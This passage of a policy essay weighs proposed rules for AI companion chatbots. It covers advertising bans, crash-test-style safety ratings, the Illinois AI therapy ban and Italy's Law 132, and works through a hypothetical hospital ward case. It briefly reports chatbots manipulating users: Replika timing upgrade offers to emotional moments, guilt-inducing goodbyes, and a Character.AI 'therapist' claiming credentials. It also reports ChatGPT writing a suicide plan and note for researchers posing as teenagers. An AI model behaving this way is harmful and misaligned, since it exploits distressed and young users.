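Critics object that a duty of care is vague. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) warns that companies afraid of lawsuits would restrict useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. That objection is stronger against the American bills the paper discusses, which require companies to prevent "harm" in general, than against a ban on named tactics such as guilt-inducing goodbyes. The duty to monitor outcomes is the vaguest part of Goutbeek's list, and a regulator would need to specify which outcomes.

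Goutbeek would also ban advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes, unless the provider shows that its product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy. In January 2026, OpenAI announced advertising on the free version of ChatGPT. Advertising rewards a company for keeping people talking and for learning intimate things about them. Goutbeek argues that a company that charges for subscriptions has interests closer to the user's, because each message costs it money.

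The companion market gives reason to doubt the second half of that argument. Replika sells subscriptions, yet it pushed them on BEUC's testers at emotional moments. A subscription company also loses money when a user cancels, so it too has a reason to make leaving painful.

An advertising ban could also take free services away from people who can't afford a subscription. Goutbeek replies that tools with real medical benefits should reach patients through the health service, and that losing free access to tools that don't work is no special injustice. This reply overlooks comfort that is real but not medical, such as the brief relief from loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues measured. Goutbeek's narrower option, a ban on paid influence inside the chatbot's answers, would take less away from users. No major provider sold such influence when Goutbeek wrote, so the ban would not have ended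 anyone's free service. ITIF would only require providers to disclose paid influence.

### Safety ratings modelled on car crash tests

Goutbeek proposes a body for companions similar to Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997 and published the results as star ratings. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but when the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the maker stopped producing it. Goutbeek cites research in which five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars.

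The testing body would check how chatbots respond to a crisis, whether they flatter users or pressure them to stay, and whether safeguards weaken in long conversations or in some languages. Companies could not use their terms of service to block the testers, and would have to show the ratings to customers. Euro NCAP's car safety ratings also influence fleet managers and insurers. Hospitals could use companion ratings in a similar way, and put pressure on companies by refusing to buy companions with poor scores.

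Short tests can miss serious failures. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds, and ChatGPT produced a suicide plan and note after 65 minutes. They were trying to provoke a failure, so the result shows what the safeguards allowed, not what a typical teenager would see.

Goutbeek's comparison with Euro NCAP is weakest on validation. Researchers could check Euro NCAP's stars against injuries on real roads, but no data yet show which chatbot scores predict harm. A company can also change its model the day after a test. Ratings could start with behaviour that anyone would consider bad, such as ignoring a suicidal message or claiming a qualification the chatbot doesn't have, and leave out warmth until there is better evidence about how much is too much.

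### Oversight by health authorities

Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues for treating companions as a threat to public health, mainly because of the danger to children. The US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence before it allows a drug or device onto the market, and can remove unsafe products. According to the commentary, the same approach would justify banning minors from companions and eliminating addictive features.

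The commentary rests partly on the case of Megan Garcia's son, and states as fact that the chatbot convinced him to kill himself, though no court has ruled on that claim. Its comparison with medicines is a bigger problem. By its figures, bringing a device to market takes about seven years, far longer than companies keep a language model in use. A maker would also have to prove a health benefit, and the month-long trials found none. For adults, requiring full approval would amount to banning products that mostly do no measurable harm.

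Health authorities could instead collect reports of harm, as they do for medicines. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), from a commission that advises Virginia's legislature, recommends that companies report serious incidents to the state's health departments and that community mental health services record crises linked to digital products.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has only begun to discuss the subject. On 5 June 2026, four days before Whitton's speech, its bioethics committee held a session on chatbots and young people's health. The Council's *Evaluating the ethical and human rights implications of chatbots* (2026) summarises the session, which produced no rule. Speakers said that several sets of rules might apply to a chatbot but none covered it adequately. They called for clearer labels and an ethical framework for chatbots that young people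 are likely to use. Makers of specialised health apps acknowledged that such products reach the market without prior assessment or clear rules on liability.

### Psychological harm, labels and a single enforcer

BEUC wants the AI Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harm even without physical injury, and to put stricter duties on the most immersive companions. The Commission's guidelines already take a similar approach, but they don't bind courts. BEUC's joint study with Sciences Po also calls for an EU liability regime that eases victims' burden of proof, lets them claim for psychological damage and strengthens collective lawsuits.

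Garcia's case shows why families want courts to presume that the app caused the harm, since the company held most of the evidence about how its app worked. But lonely and distressed people seek out chatbots, so this presumption might make a company pay for an illness that began before the user downloaded its app. Courts could instead reduce the imbalance in evidence by ordering companies to hand over chat logs and safety tests.

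The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, asks in its *Response to the public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* for every advert, app and social media post to state clearly whether the product is for wellness or medical use. Without such a label, a product that promises to "alleviate" stress can escape the medical device rules that a promise to treat anxiety would trigger. The label would help a hospital buyer more than a distressed user. The notice under Character.AI's "therapist" did not stop the character from claiming professional duties.

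The think tank also wants to ban companies from using inferences about people's mental states to keep them engaged, sell to them or set prices. The ban would stop practices such as Replika's timing of its offers. A regulator would have to distinguish these practices from ordinary kindness, because a companion that detects sadness may comfort the user, which also keeps the user talking. It would be easy to prove a violation if an upgrade offer came straight after a sad message, but not if the companion only used a warmer tone.

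The third demand is a central EU agency to enforce all the digital rules. It would end the division of companion app supervision among different authorities, but member states would have to agree to fund it.

### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

Illinois went furthest in August 2025. Both chambers of its legislature passed the law unanimously, according to the state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025). Under Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but may not let it:

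- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication";
- produce treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- "detect emotions or mental states".

Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The definition of therapeutic communication includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress." Companion apps do much of this, but the definition covers only conversations in a clinical or professional setting. The law also exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy. A psychologist in Chicago therefore may not use a companion app to comfort a client, but people there can still confide in the same app at home.

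Religious counselling is also exempt if clergy or other religious leaders provide it and it is explicitly faith-based. This exemption would not cover the humanist pastoral carers whose work Whitton described. They could still work in Illinois as long as they did not offer therapy, but a chaplain's legal position would be clearer.

There is very little evidence of the Illinois law's effects. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that the state investigates complaints and that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois until its maker knew what the law required. So the law has changed which services people can get, but nobody has shown whether Ash's users found a therapist, switched to ChatGPT or went without help. The state branch of the National Association of Social Workers praised the law, which also protects its members from competition.

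### Italy's law on AI in health care

Italy's Law 132, in force since 10 October 2025, is gentler. Article 7 of Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) gives patients the right to know when AI is in use and forbids the health system to use AI to restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds. AI systems must be reliable and regularly checked and updated. They may support prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but the decision is "always" left to doctors. *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025), from the national doctors' federation FNOMCeO, presented the article to members under the heading "medical act".

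This protects human decisions but not human company. A hospital could replace evening visitors with a chatbot and still comply by telling patients about it, because the software would not be choosing a treatment. The article does not mention nurses or psychologists, who do much of the talking to patients.

Its practical force is also uncertain. Under Article 3, the law adds no duties for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, and Article 7 sets no penalty of its own. A patient's lawyer might still cite it against a doctor who followed software blindly. Evidence of its effects would be hard to find because Italian doctors were responsible for treatment before the law passed.

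### Adults who want a companion

Adults are entitled to choose whom or what they talk to, even when the choice does them no good. This objection is strongest against rules that take products off the market and much weaker against rules for institutions, since a patient whose hospital is barred from supplying a companion can still open one on a phone.

JCOTS suggests a compromise. Chatbots would limit flattery, avoid presenting themselves as human and refuse romance by default, but adults could lift these limits through an account. Like an opt-in under the Digital Fairness Act, this would change little for Replika's customers, but it could protect people who start using a work assistant and gradually come to confide in it. In the United States, even this proposal may face the free-speech objection that Character.AI raised in Garcia's case.

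A patient on a ward has less freedom than someone at home. Refusing the chatbot is a real choice only if the patient would still have some company, so respect for autonomy is a reason to guarantee human company. Some patients are also confused at night, and a hospital can't treat their continued chatting as consent.

### People on waiting lists

Banning chatbots would not increase the number of therapists. ITIF reports that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and waits for care in England are also long. A mediocre chatbot may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise get no help.

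Trial evidence supports this, though not for companions. Goutbeek cites a 2025 randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. The benefit may not last. JCOTS describes a study of chatbots trained for treatment in which symptoms had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

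These results count against the Illinois law, which stops a clinic from giving even a well-tested chatbot to people on its waiting list, but not against the Dresden proposal, which would let a chatbot treat patients once it had passed the tests. Under Utah's HB 452, licensed therapists must help develop and review mental health chatbots, and makers must test that the output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed person. ITIF recommends this model and argues that chatbots should not face a higher standard than human professionals. The comparison of risks is fair, but rare harms would be very hard to measure in tests of ordinary size.

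A health service could also mistake dropout for recovery. NCPS warns that people who stop using an app may have given up, so managers should find out why they left. A simple safeguard would be to let patients keep their place on the waiting list while they use a chatbot, so that a clinic can't shorten the list just by giving them access to one.

### Telling companions from other chatbots

JCOTS concluded that lawmakers cannot usefully separate AI companions from other chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the underlying technology and its design. It cites a UK survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which 79% had used an AI companion, and their favourite was ChatGPT.

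The same report also contains contrary evidence from a test of 25 chatbots with simulated teenage emergencies such as suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companions, and recognised the need for professional help in 90% of cases, compared with 40% for companions. The product category therefore does predict safety, at least in a crisis. ITIF's own reason for wanting separate definitions is that broad ones also cover customer-service bots and voice assistants.

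Regulators could act on these findings together by inspecting companion apps first, because they perform worse, and applying the basic safety rules to every chatbot that people confide in. JCOTS would exempt products by their features, for example chatbots that cannot talk to one user for more than three hours at a stretch. That limit is generous, since someone could confide in an exempt chatbot for two hours every night.

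Deciding which software counts as a companion is mostly not a problem in care settings, because a hospital knows why it is giving a patient a chatbot. A rule could cover any AI that an institution supplies to keep people company, whether ChatGPT or Replika.

### Whether device status blocks research

According to Goutbeek, to study how chatbots affect psychiatric patients, researchers would have to treat the chatbot as a medical device and meet registration and approval requirements, even though the same patients already use it freely at home. If so, widening the definition of a medical device could prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that regulators need. Goutbeek wants the Digital Fairness Act to let academics and clinicians study any system that people may legally use for their wellbeing.

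Not all research is blocked. The Danish team that searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots did not have to give anyone a device, and Kirk and colleagues ran large trials with ordinary volunteers. EU law also has a procedure for testing uncertified devices on patients. But an academic using it would need safety documents that only the maker holds, and OpenAI has little reason to provide them for a study that might embarrass it. This is a real obstacle to the most useful kind of study, a randomised trial with people who are already ill.

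Lawmakers could accept both the Dresden proposal and Goutbeek's. A company selling therapy would need approval, while an independent team studying a product already in public use would need only ethical review and an emergency plan.

### An overnight companion on a hospital ward

A hospital in the EU wants to lend tablets with Wren, the invented companion app, to lonely patients on the 30-bed ward described earlier. Volunteers visit until 9 p.m., and two staff work through the night. Wren's developer promises company and makes no medical claim. The manager wonders whether one person could then cover the ward at night.

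| Rule | Requires | Forbids | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed person, limited to existing contact | Keeping the volunteers' round for patients who want it | Replacing that round with Wren | Offering Wren after nine |
| No counting of chatbot time | Reporting staff hours alone | Presenting Wren's hours as care | Cutting the night post openly |
| Device status by function (Dresden) | Approval if Wren gives therapy-like guidance | Posing as a therapist | Ordinary conversation |
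| Duty of care (Goutbeek) | Clinical advice on design, monitoring, a closure plan | Guilt-inducing goodbyes | How the hospital and the maker share the work |
| Advertising limits (Goutbeek) | Nothing further | Adverts on the tablets | Selling patients a subscription after discharge |
| Safety ratings (Goutbeek) | Showing the hospital Wren's score | Blocking the testers | Buying Wren despite a poor score |
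| Health regulator (Brookings) | Proof of safety and benefit, if extended to adults | Use before approval | Adults, as the argument centres on children |
| BEUC's demands | Compensation for proven psychological harm | Impersonating licensed professionals | Whether the hospital pays too |
| Centre for Future Generations' demands | A "wellness" label | Using a patient's sadness to prolong the chat | Using it to alert a nurse |
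| Council of Europe session | Nothing binding | Nothing | Everything |
| Illinois law | A licensed professional for any therapy | AI comforting a therapist's clients | Company that is not therapy |
| Italian law | Telling patients that Wren is AI | Leaving treatment decisions to Wren | Replacing the volunteers |

The Illinois law would be the hardest to apply. Its list of forbidden uses applies to licensed therapists, a group that excludes doctors and does not mention ordinary ward nurses. A hospital psychologist who handed out the tablets to comfort clients would probably break the law, while a ward nurse who handed them out for company might not. But if the hospital advertised Wren as improving patients' mental health, it would be offering therapy and would need a licensed professional, who is not allowed to let AI talk to patients for them.

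Suppose Marta, who is 82 and has broken her hip, talks to Wren about football at two in the morning and then writes that she is afraid of dying. Under the Illinois definition, the football talk is not therapeutic communication, but a reassuring reply to her fear could be if it were given in a clinic. Under the Dresden proposal, Wren should offer basic information and refer her to a professional. A general duty of care would call for much the same response.

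On a ward, that professional is the night nurse. The hospital would have to decide which messages trigger an alert, tell Marta before she starts that staff may see what she writes, and check how quickly someone comes. If the manager has cut the second post, Marta's alert goes to the only nurse on duty, who may be busy with another patient.
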